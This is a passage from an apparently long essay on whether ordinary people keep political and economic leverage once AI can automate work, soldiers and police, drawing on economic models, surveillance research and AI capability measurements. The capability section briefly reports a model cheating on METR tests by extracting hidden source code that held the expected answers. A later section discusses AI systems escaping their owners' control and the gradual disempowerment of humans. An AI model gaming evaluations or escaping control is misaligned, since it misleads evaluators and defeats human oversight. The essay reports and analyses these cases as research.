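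Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mainly about speed. A Carnegie Endowment paper groups them with "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement labour over several decades or longer. That would give people time to use the leverage they still had. But as *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects, a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike anything before it. An AI system that was good at office work could help a company plan its own reorganisation, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Narayanan says the claim holds unless a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

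### What economic models imply about full automation

Economists who model full automation work out where it would lead and set aside how long it would take. Korinek and Suh study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines become able to do increasingly demanding tasks. They also assume that tasks are complements, so an abundance of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

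The results depend on whether tasks can keep getting harder. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages can rise forever. If the capacity of the human brain sets a limit on difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and a worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

Wages can collapse even earlier. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of machine capacity for each unit of labour. The wage starts at 1 and rises to nearly 7 as automation reaches four-fifths of tasks, because people are scarce and every remaining task needs them. It falls back to 1 by the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, because there are then more workers than the remaining tasks require, and the surplus workers have to compete with machines. Wages can recover if a long tail of difficult tasks remains after a burst of automation, because firms then build more machines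 until labour is scarce again.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the same account of the industrial age. Labour became the scarce factor of production, and its average return rose to about twenty times what people need to survive. Once machines can replace people perfectly, nothing keeps labour scarce or its return high.

Restrepo assumes that AI could do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. For the economy to keep growing, there must be more bottleneck work or its price must rise without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, moving goods, science and policing. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the courts and academic economics.

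Under these assumptions AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A converts computing power into goods. Machines and people now add to each other's output, whereas before they multiplied it. A worker's pay equals the value of the computing power the worker saves, which is more than zero but does not grow with the economy. As Q increases, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

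People might keep many jobs in such an economy. Fortune (2026) summed up this part of Restrepo's theory as the claim that most work is not important enough to bother replacing. Computing power would go to fusion energy or defending the planet against asteroids before hotel reception desks. Wages in the jobs people kept would stay too low to make automating those jobs worthwhile.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This is compatible with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, because Restrepo is comparing the AGI economy with one that uses no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's example, partial automation raises the wage almost sevenfold before the collapse, which erases that gain but leaves the wage no lower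 than it was before any automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar point in *Discussion*, saying it is unclear whether workers would benefit from moving to full automation from where they are today.

The guarantee also requires that computing power and human skill be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for any other scarce input. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and shows that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but a worker who owned no land could still end up poorer. Korinek and Suh find that scarce minerals could halt growth and lower wages.

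Thompson and colleagues question several other steps. They argue that no amount of computing power could replace athletes, because spectators value sport for the struggles and victories of people. But this would not preserve labour's role in growth, because growth needs only some tasks to expand without limit. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has, since the yearly improvement in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Even when a machine can do a job, it may be too expensive to use. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Finally, they warn that Restrepo's assumption that workers are paid what their work is worth could fail if the owners of AI companies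 gained too much political power.

A single exception to full automation can change the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground. If one essential physical task can never be automated, and physical and mental work combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power grows. If physical work has a weight of 30 per cent in production, for example, labour's share is 30 per cent.

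### High wages without leverage

These models are mostly about wages. The threshold claim is about leverage, and wages can be a poor guide to it. Take the textbook production formula with equal weights and an elasticity of two:

Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)²

Keep labour (L) at 1 and add machines (K):

| Machines (K) | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output | Output lost in a total strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
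| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2,550.25 | 25.25 | 1% | 2% |

Workers in the second row earn 5.5 times as much as in the first, so the machines have made them materially better off. But a government that looked only at pay would miss that a strike by every worker in the country now stops about a sixth of production, down from three-quarters.

Whether the strikers could win depends on whether they demand a fixed sum or a fixed share of output. With one machine, the owners normally receive 0.5, and during a strike they keep all of the reduced output, which is 0.25. They would give up a tenth of normal output, or 0.1, to avoid losing 0.25. With 100 machines, a strike lowers their income from 27.5 to 25. This loss of 2.5 is ten times as large, but a tenth of normal output is now about 3, so they would refuse to give it up. Adding machines therefore makes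 a fixed sum easier to win and a fixed share harder. So in the earlier example of an elite deciding whether to concede, the elite's loss from withheld work can grow while the people's bargaining position gets worse, if the concession they want grows faster than the loss.

An elasticity below one reverses all this. At one half, the same formula becomes Y = 2KL/(K + L). With L held at 1, raising K from 1 to 100 does not quite double output, labour's share rises from 50 to 99 per cent, and a total strike still stops production. Whether workers remain necessary therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, but today's value may be a poor guide to the future. In Restrepo's theory, people and machines depend on each other only until AI takes over the last bottleneck, so an elasticity measured before then would make workers look safer than they were.

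Workers can also have leverage when their wages are low. In the earlier example of an economy with ten units of machine capacity per unit of labour, the formula that Korinek and Suh use makes wages equal to a machine's earnings if machines can do 95 per cent of tasks. Yet nothing can be produced without people in the other 5 per cent, so a total strike would stop the economy. But if only some workers walked out, even nearly half of them, the others could fill the tasks that still needed people, and output would fall by only about 4 per cent. If machines could do those tasks too, even a total strike would reduce output by just 9 per cent.

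In an economy that still needed workers, their leverage would depend on whether they could act together. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* treats this as a general condition for leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food but lived too far apart to use the power this gave them. Soviet citizens were educated and indispensable, but censorship and surveillance kept them from organising.

The essay's main concern is the opposite case, in which everyone has a job and can communicate freely but no longer does anything vital. If all podcasters, personal chefs and fitness instructors went on strike, nothing would happen. This objection applies equally to Imas's relational sector and to the supplementary work that Restrepo expects people to keep. People could be fully employed in these jobs and still lose almost all their economic leverage.

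Courts are an exception because judges can refuse to approve an eviction or an arrest, and measures of output don't capture that power. Judges keep it as long as the government is willing to obey its own courts. Restrepo counts judicial work as supplementary because an economy might grow without more of it, and Korinek and Suh include judges among the "nostalgic jobs" that a society might reserve for people after machines could do them.

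Countries have become more democratic as their workers moved out of factories, which the essay admits is the opposite of what one might expect if service jobs carry so little leverage. The essay explains this with the example of France, where services make up about 80 per cent of the economy. Strikes in the remaining 20 per cent can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. The essay calls this explanation unsatisfying because it is so hard to test. If it is right, democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last people in material work.

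## The case that cooperation can outlast the need for people

If machines replaced the last dockers and lorry drivers, a general strike would do little harm. A government could still have reason to keep its elections and courts, because powerful people also use them to deal with one another. Ordinary people might find new ways to put pressure on a government, and the owners of the machines might not stay in control of them. Some powerful people might also share simply because they think it is right.

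### What elites gain from elections and courts

An election settles who governs without a civil war. Suppose two factions have an even chance of winning a war over a state worth 100, and the war would destroy 40. If they fight, each expects half of the remaining 60, or 30. If they hold an election that each is equally likely to win, each expects 50, and the loser can try again a few years later. Factions whose factories ran without staff would have the same reason to prefer the election. They would also want courts, because the owner of an automated factory needs a judge who can stop the president, or a richer rival, from taking it.

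But a small circle of insiders can have both benefits, orderly succession and secure property, without including anyone else. Venetian nobles elected their doge for about five hundred years while ordinary Venetians had no vote. Magna Carta protected English barons from their king in 1215 but did little for the unfree peasants who worked their land. Similarly, two factions could settle a succession by a vote of 500 shareholders, and a court could protect only those shareholders' property.

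Robot armies would also give the losers of an election less reason to accept the result. When armies consisted of ordinary citizens, the party with the most voters could probably raise the most soldiers, so an election gave both sides some idea of who would win a war. But if one faction owns most of the drones, it might have a 30 per cent chance of winning the election and an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. If winning is worth 100, the faction can expect 30 from the election and perhaps 48 from the war, after subtracting the costs of fighting. The factions could still avoid war by striking a bargain, but its terms would depend on how many drones each side had and hardly at all on how many voters.

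One weakness of agreements among insiders is that nobody outside the circle enforces them. China's constitution limited presidents to two terms until 2018, when the legislature abolished the limit and let Xi Jinping stay on. Exclusion can also spread. If the owners of a country's 60 largest firms can seize the 40 smallest, the owners of the 31 largest could later seize the other 29. The owner of the fiftieth-largest firm would gain from the first seizure but lose everything in the second, so an owner who looks ahead should oppose both. Such owners could together defend rights for everyone, which is a clear line, but they could also defend a narrower one, such as rights for everyone who owns shares in an AI company.

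Even if institutions survive, they may do very little. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that democratic oversight already fails to reverse the inequality that private power creates, and he expects it to fail against AI too. He overstates the first point, because taxes and public spending do reduce income inequality in rich democracies. But governments there still need their people, so their record cannot show how well oversight would work if they didn't.

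This uncertainty affects what people should do while they still have leverage. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A later government could repeal the tax, so the plan works only if the law can outlast the pressure that produced it. Constitutional hurdles and habit might delay a repeal for a long time, but they are a less certain protection than a government's need for its people's support.

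### Bad information and disloyal deputies

Rulers who abolish elections and a free press also hurt themselves. The economist David Yang (2024), in *China*, names incentives and information as the two key challenges for autocracies. Subordinates who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, and *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) points out that their flattery guarantees neither loyalty nor truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which the problem reinforces itself. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises what he would lose if he fell, so he appoints loyal people over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely.

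These failings give ordinary people only limited protection. Mao's Great Leap Forward, which the same paper gives as an example of such a decision, starved millions of people, yet the regime stayed in power. Bad information gives a ruler a reason to include his people only if he expects it to make him lose power, perhaps to a better-governed rival.

AI might also let rulers get the information that elections provide without holding elections. Von Knebel thinks skill at handling information is the advantage democracies are most likely to lose. Machine learning benefits from centralized data, and a ruler who doesn't care about privacy can centralize it.

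The political scientist Eddie Yang disagrees in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He argues that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so the more a state represses them, the less its AI systems can learn from what they write. An earlier abstract of his work, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with data on Chinese censorship in which the AI censored less accurately as earlier censorship and repression increased. Posts from foreign platforms do not make up for the missing data, according to the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), because people inside China use different slang and codes. Chinese censors therefore still rely on human reviewers for ambiguous cases.

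But speech is only one source of data. Cameras and payment records show where people go and whom they meet, even when people censor what they write. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a loop that runs in the opposite direction from Yang's, in which better AI improves surveillance, which supplies more data to improve the AI. Both effects could occur at once, so a state could know a lot about people's movements but little about their opinions.

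*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues on statistical grounds that a surveillance system must trade off missing opponents against flagging innocent people, whatever kind of data it uses and however much processing power it has. If ten people in a population of a million are real threats to the regime, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police demand stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, they will harass fewer innocent people but miss more opponents.

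Better technology could still make the trade-off much less severe. If the police ran a second check that was equally accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion. A third such check would leave about one. Real checks would do worse, because an innocent person who looks suspicious to one system will often look suspicious to another. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to find or identify that person. That may be enough for a ruler to remove the leaders of a movement.

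Rulers also care about false alarms partly because they need the people they wrong. During the Covid pandemic, China gave people health codes on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. Protests against the restrictions broke out across the country in November 2022, and the government lifted most of the rules in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian list mounting economic and administrative strain as part of the background. A government whose factories and offices ran without people could have kept its residents at home with far less strain, so it would have had less reason to correct its mistake.

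The health codes illustrate the problem of disloyal deputies too. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Officials also adjust the figures they report to look competent to their superiors. Software would have no career to protect and would never plan a palace coup out of ambition or resentment, so a ruler might prefer it to human deputies.

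Veitch doubts that AI deputies would make authoritarian rulers safer. The police cannot frighten or imprison an AI agent, and he argues that any loyalty it showed would be simulated. But rulers need obedience from their deputies, and simulated loyalty would be enough if it were reliable. Veitch is more persuasive when he warns that autonomous systems may develop in ways nobody predicted. A ruler would also have to trust the engineers who trained and maintained the software. He would have fewer people to watch than in a human bureaucracy, but any one of these engineers might be able to turn the whole system against him.

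### New leverage for ordinary people

Ordinary people can use AI too, not only governments. Some developers let anyone download their models, and a movement could use one to plan a boycott, translate its leaflets or understand the law. Cheap drones could let a small group threaten a power station or data centre that no crowd could reach, but this would also bring the dangers to everyone else that von Knebel warns of.

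A useful tool does not always give its owner leverage. An AI lawyer helps a tenant only if the court still has to listen. A family with its own farm robots may be able to live without wages, but nobody else loses anything if the family stops working. Such independence is valuable because it makes people harder to starve into obedience, but it does not give them a say in government.

The balance also depends on who owns the computing power. Suppose a protest movement and a government have the same model, but the movement can afford to run 100 copies and the government a million. The difference would hardly matter for some tasks, such as planning a boycott, where one good plan may be enough. But it would give the government a huge advantage in tasks such as searching a computer network for weaknesses or reading every message in a country. Governments and large companies might also keep the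 best systems to themselves. People who used AI through a company's servers would be in an even weaker position, because the company could cut them off.

Wider ownership of computing power would help only as long as courts protected it. Workers at a power station physically control its switches, but a million small shareholders in a data centre have only a legal claim, which someone must be willing to enforce.

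AI might help most with organising, since people who are angry at a government often don't know how many others feel the same. Citizens of authoritarian states have already found ways around surveillance. In 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to look for. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the censors can't collect their coded phrases and train AI on them.

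Fear is harder to overcome than censorship. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, treat silence as a strategic choice by people who weigh the risk of saying what they think. In a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2026, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*) found that people express political views less when they believe the state is watching. Because the belief alone has this effect, a government can benefit from surveillance that works badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff that can collapse once people see the system fail. An AI assistant might help people recognize the bluff, but an assistant that reads their messages could also be used to inform on them.

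Even people who overcome their fear and organise can lose. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces of Iran, where the government had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code for women. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Better tools for organising would have changed the outcome only if they had also made the gunmen less willing to shoot.

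### If the owners lose control

So far, the elites in these arguments have controlled their machines. AI systems that could run an entire economy would also run its arms factories, power stations and communications, and their owners would be safe only as long as the systems did what the owners wanted. If the systems stopped doing so, the contest would no longer be between elites and everyone else. Veitch expects authoritarian governments to face both AI that escapes their control and a growing number of redundant, angry citizens at the same time. He thinks these governments would look for human scapegoats because they could not punish the machines.

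Elites could also lose power without any machine breaking a rule. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all the work and buy most of what companies produce. They also come to outnumber human voters, so people have little political power even when they vote as a bloc. A few people still matter to the economy because they own robots, but only where the law still allows such ownership.

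This story is not a forecast, but it shows a gap in the argument that institutions will persist. In the story, elections and companies continue, but people lose power because most voters and customers are machines. A country that wanted to protect its people would have to preserve both elections and the rule that only humans vote.

Gradual disempowerment could lead to the same outcome even if robots gained no rights and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Making AI obedient would therefore solve the problem that worries Veitch but could do nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment.

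A supporter of the threshold claim can accept all of this, because ordinary people lose their leverage whether elites or machines end up in charge. The owners might also keep control for decades, while people's lives depended on whether the owners shared. Still, the possibility of losing control of the machines gives elites and the public a common interest. Elites who distrusted their machines might keep human staff in power stations, courts and armies as a safeguard, and those people could refuse orders. But this safeguard might need only a few thousand trusted people, who could look after themselves and neglect everyone else.

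### Sharing out of conviction

People sometimes make large sacrifices for others who have little power over them. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, its government paid the slave owners £20 million, about two-fifths of its annual spending. Many of the campaigners for abolition had nothing to gain from it. Need and fear played some part, since enslaved people in Jamaica had staged a major revolt less than two years earlier. The people who had been enslaved also received no compensation.

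The treatment of animals is a less encouraging precedent. Animals cannot vote or strike, and many people care about them, but most of those people still buy meat from factory farms because it is cheaper. Unlike animals, humans can at least argue their own case, and for a generation or two members of an elite would have friends and relatives outside it.

A shared national identity might be more dependable than general kindness, because it gives rich and poor a reason to see each other as one people. But mass participation helped create that identity, as recruits from distant villages served together and children learned a common language in schools that employers and armies wanted. If governments no longer needed soldiers or educated workers, they might let these institutions decline, and the shared identity could fade too. An elite might also stay devoted to its nation but decide that only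 some of the population belonged to it.

Competition between states would test even sincere commitments. In an example with invented numbers, two countries start with equal automated economies, and one of them gives nothing to people who do no work. Each economy grows by 20 per cent a year if the country reinvests everything, and by proportionally less if it gives part of its output to those people.

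| Share of output the generous country gives away | Its yearly growth | How much larger its rival is after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 18% |
| 30% | 14% | 179% |

A country could probably live with a rival that was 3 per cent larger, and perhaps with one that was 18 per cent larger, especially if it had nuclear weapons or could defend itself more cheaply than others could attack. A rival almost three times its size would be more dangerous. Competition would therefore threaten expensive commitments much more than cheap ones. The greatest danger might come early, before growth had made it cheap to provide everyone with a decent living. A country that kept its commitment through that period could afford to continue.

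Elites who wanted to keep sharing could try to bind their successors by building AI systems that refused to help take away people's rights. A police robot that would not fire on a peaceful crowd would limit the government as conscripts once did when they refused to fire. But governments might prefer to buy robots that obeyed every order, and whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal. Owners who worried about losing control would also object, because a machine that disobeys them on principle is hard to tell from one that has escaped their control.

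### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. The two sides disagree about whether machines can run production alone or will always depend on work that large numbers of people could withhold to stop it. They also disagree about whether machines can police a hostile population or occupy a country without many willing soldiers, and whether a government can rule for long if its people consider it illegitimate.

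The historical dispute is whether elites extended votes and public spending because they needed workers and soldiers, or for reasons that would remain after automation. The last question is how rulers behave when they do not need their people. The evidence includes oil states and the treatment of people who have stopped working, such as pensioners.

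## How far machines have replaced human work

In late 2026 AI systems can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours, yet every large economy still depends on its workers. A company can use AI in every department and still have to close if its staff walk out. The threshold claim is about how much output would continue without people, which researchers have measured far less often than what AI systems can do or how many firms use them.

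### What AI systems can do

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of capability. A model's 50 per cent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, however quickly the AI works. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts have also done, and fits a curve to the results. Such a curve can take the form

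p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of under ten minutes. An owner who wanted to dismiss the entire staff would need something close to 99 per cent, or a machine that could catch its own mistakes.

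When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time for more recent models at about four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, which supports the expectation that machines will soon replace people. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

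Shorter horizons are rough estimates too. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent. Models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model in one case extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model in the same set-up, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. The need to check such a model's work is a reason to keep people until another machine can do the checking.

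A long horizon does not mean that AI can do anyone's whole job. METR compares its figure with the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The horizon can also be much shorter outside software. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that rate, 16 hours would become about 10 to 24 minutes.

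AI agents have particular trouble with work that has no clear right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors scored its write-ups 2 and 1 out of 6. In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its credit. When automated reviewers criticised the research, it added caveats to its findings and carried on.

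Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and companies have since released stronger models. But METR found a similar weakness in November, when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, even though progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. These results favour the view that people will go on choosing goals and judging results. They also give some support to the technical part of the threshold claim, because the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues needed nobody to write or run their code.

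Scores are lower still on GDPx, a test that imitates professional work, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Agents have up to eight hours for each task, in eleven fields that include chip design, finance and law. In the finance tasks, they must find what they need among thousands of files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Safety filters lowered the scores of two of the top three models. The fourteen start-ups that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so they have a commercial reason to expose gaps in what the models can do. Even allowing for both, these results give law firms no grounds to replace their lawyers with agents.

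### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have the newest systems and the people who understand them best, so they should be among the first employers able to do without staff. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agents are taking over more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents complete a task alone. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

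OpenAI's earlier figures, which ran to July, show that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If they meant it, the agents weaken the bargaining power of any one colleague, but a team that made this trade would still depend on its remaining members.

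Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80 per cent success rate on four-hour tasks. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach the same rate on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the gap comes from how METR measures time. An expert who knows the field may finish one of its tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so four hours on METR's scale could be 24 minutes for OpenAI's staff. This can't explain the whole gap, because Naam finds differences of 33 and 41 times when he compares the companies' figures with projections for newer models.

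Outsiders can rarely check what companies claim about themselves, but Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal data and staff in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called this estimate very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. The public cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

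Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research and seldom does it fully autonomously. So for now, AI makes these researchers more valuable, and they could halt the company's progress by leaving. But Narayanan said that AI that improves itself could upset his forecast of slow change. A company whose models speed up the development of their successors has moved some way towards such AI.

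### Other employers and young workers

Most other firms use AI far less. According to the research group Employ America, the US Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7 per cent of firms used it in September 2023. By July 2026 the share was 22 per cent, though the bureau had reworded its question. Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view on timing. It is weak evidence about how much firms still depend on workers, because the bureau counts a firm the same way whether one employee consults a chatbot or AI has replaced a department.

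Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll data from ADP up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier.

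Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to complement their own work. This resembles the first stage that Drago and Laine predicted, but the layoffs they expected next have not followed. Employment has risen among experienced workers whose jobs rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. If firms stop training beginners, these workers could become scarcer and gain leverage, at least until AI acquires their skills.

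Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But Employ America points out that recent graduates had been losing their job-market advantage since the 2010s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

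NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the financial technology company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. Firms that are growing anyway may have more money for AI, so the study does not show that AI creates junior jobs, but it is evidence against the idea that every firm that buys AI stops hiring beginners.

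AI has probably reduced some hiring of young people, but it is still unclear by how much. Even if AI caused the whole hiring gap, most of the workforce would be unaffected, and a general strike would do nearly as much damage as before.

### Where software still depends on people

Software offers the best evidence so far on whether production can continue without human effort. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. It measured each stage of the work, from writing code to releasing a finished program. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that work alone on an assigned task. Together they raised the number of "commits" (saved batches of changes) by 180 per cent. Developers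 worked on 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more software. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

Comparing the 180 per cent increase in commits with the 30 per cent increase in releases slightly exaggerates the bottleneck. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits increased by 140 per cent, still more than four times the increase in releases.

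From the way the gains shrank at each stage, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the textbook production formula, this makes ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Give AI (K) and people equal weights, and hold human effort at 1:

Y = [0.5K^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3)

One unit of AI gives an output of 1. A thousand units give about 1.26, and no amount of AI gives more than that. If human effort falls to zero, output does too.

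This is strong evidence that software development still requires people in 2026. Reviewers and release managers could hold up new programs by walking out, however much code the agents wrote. But the estimate describes the present division of work. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages, and they caution that their numbers may not apply outside software.

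A strike by software developers would also work differently from a strike by coal miners. Existing programs would keep running, so customers might notice little until something broke or an attacker found a weakness. The developers' leverage would depend on how soon that happened and whether an AI agent could make the repair.

### Robots and physical work

AI systems are much weaker at ordinary physical tasks. In its January note, METR put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A single result from an older model can't show what the best robots can do now, but it fits the observation that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. It also gives some support to the view that manual workers will keep their leverage longer than office workers.

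Robots do better in buildings designed around them. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but it still employed about 1.5 million people, many of whom picked and packed goods that robots brought them. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has gone further. For more than two decades, its robots have built other robots unattended for up to a month at a time. Its engineers still design the products and repair the machines, and workers at other companies supply the parts.

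The number of robots is therefore a poor guide to workers' leverage. If a warehouse needs 1,000 pickers, they can close it by striking, and a large pay rise for all of them would be expensive. Twenty technicians can also close a warehouse that depends on them, but the owner can afford to pay them enough to stay. The technicians may become very well paid while the former pickers lose all their influence over the company.

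Dockworkers can still stop the flow of goods through ports by striking in large numbers. In October 2024, a three-day strike by about 45,000 of them closed American ports from Maine to Texas. Automation was one issue in the dispute, and the contract they later won restricts it.

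## How far machines can replace soldiers and police

A government can get round a dock strike by ordering soldiers to unload the ships, as Britain's did in 1949. This works only if the soldiers obey. If machines could do the work, the government would no longer depend on the soldiers' obedience.

Rulers use force to fight other armies, to hold territory and to control their own people. Machines may take over these jobs at very different speeds. A drone that can destroy a truck from several kilometres away is valuable in a war, but it cannot search a house or arrest a protester.

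### Drones and infantry in Ukraine

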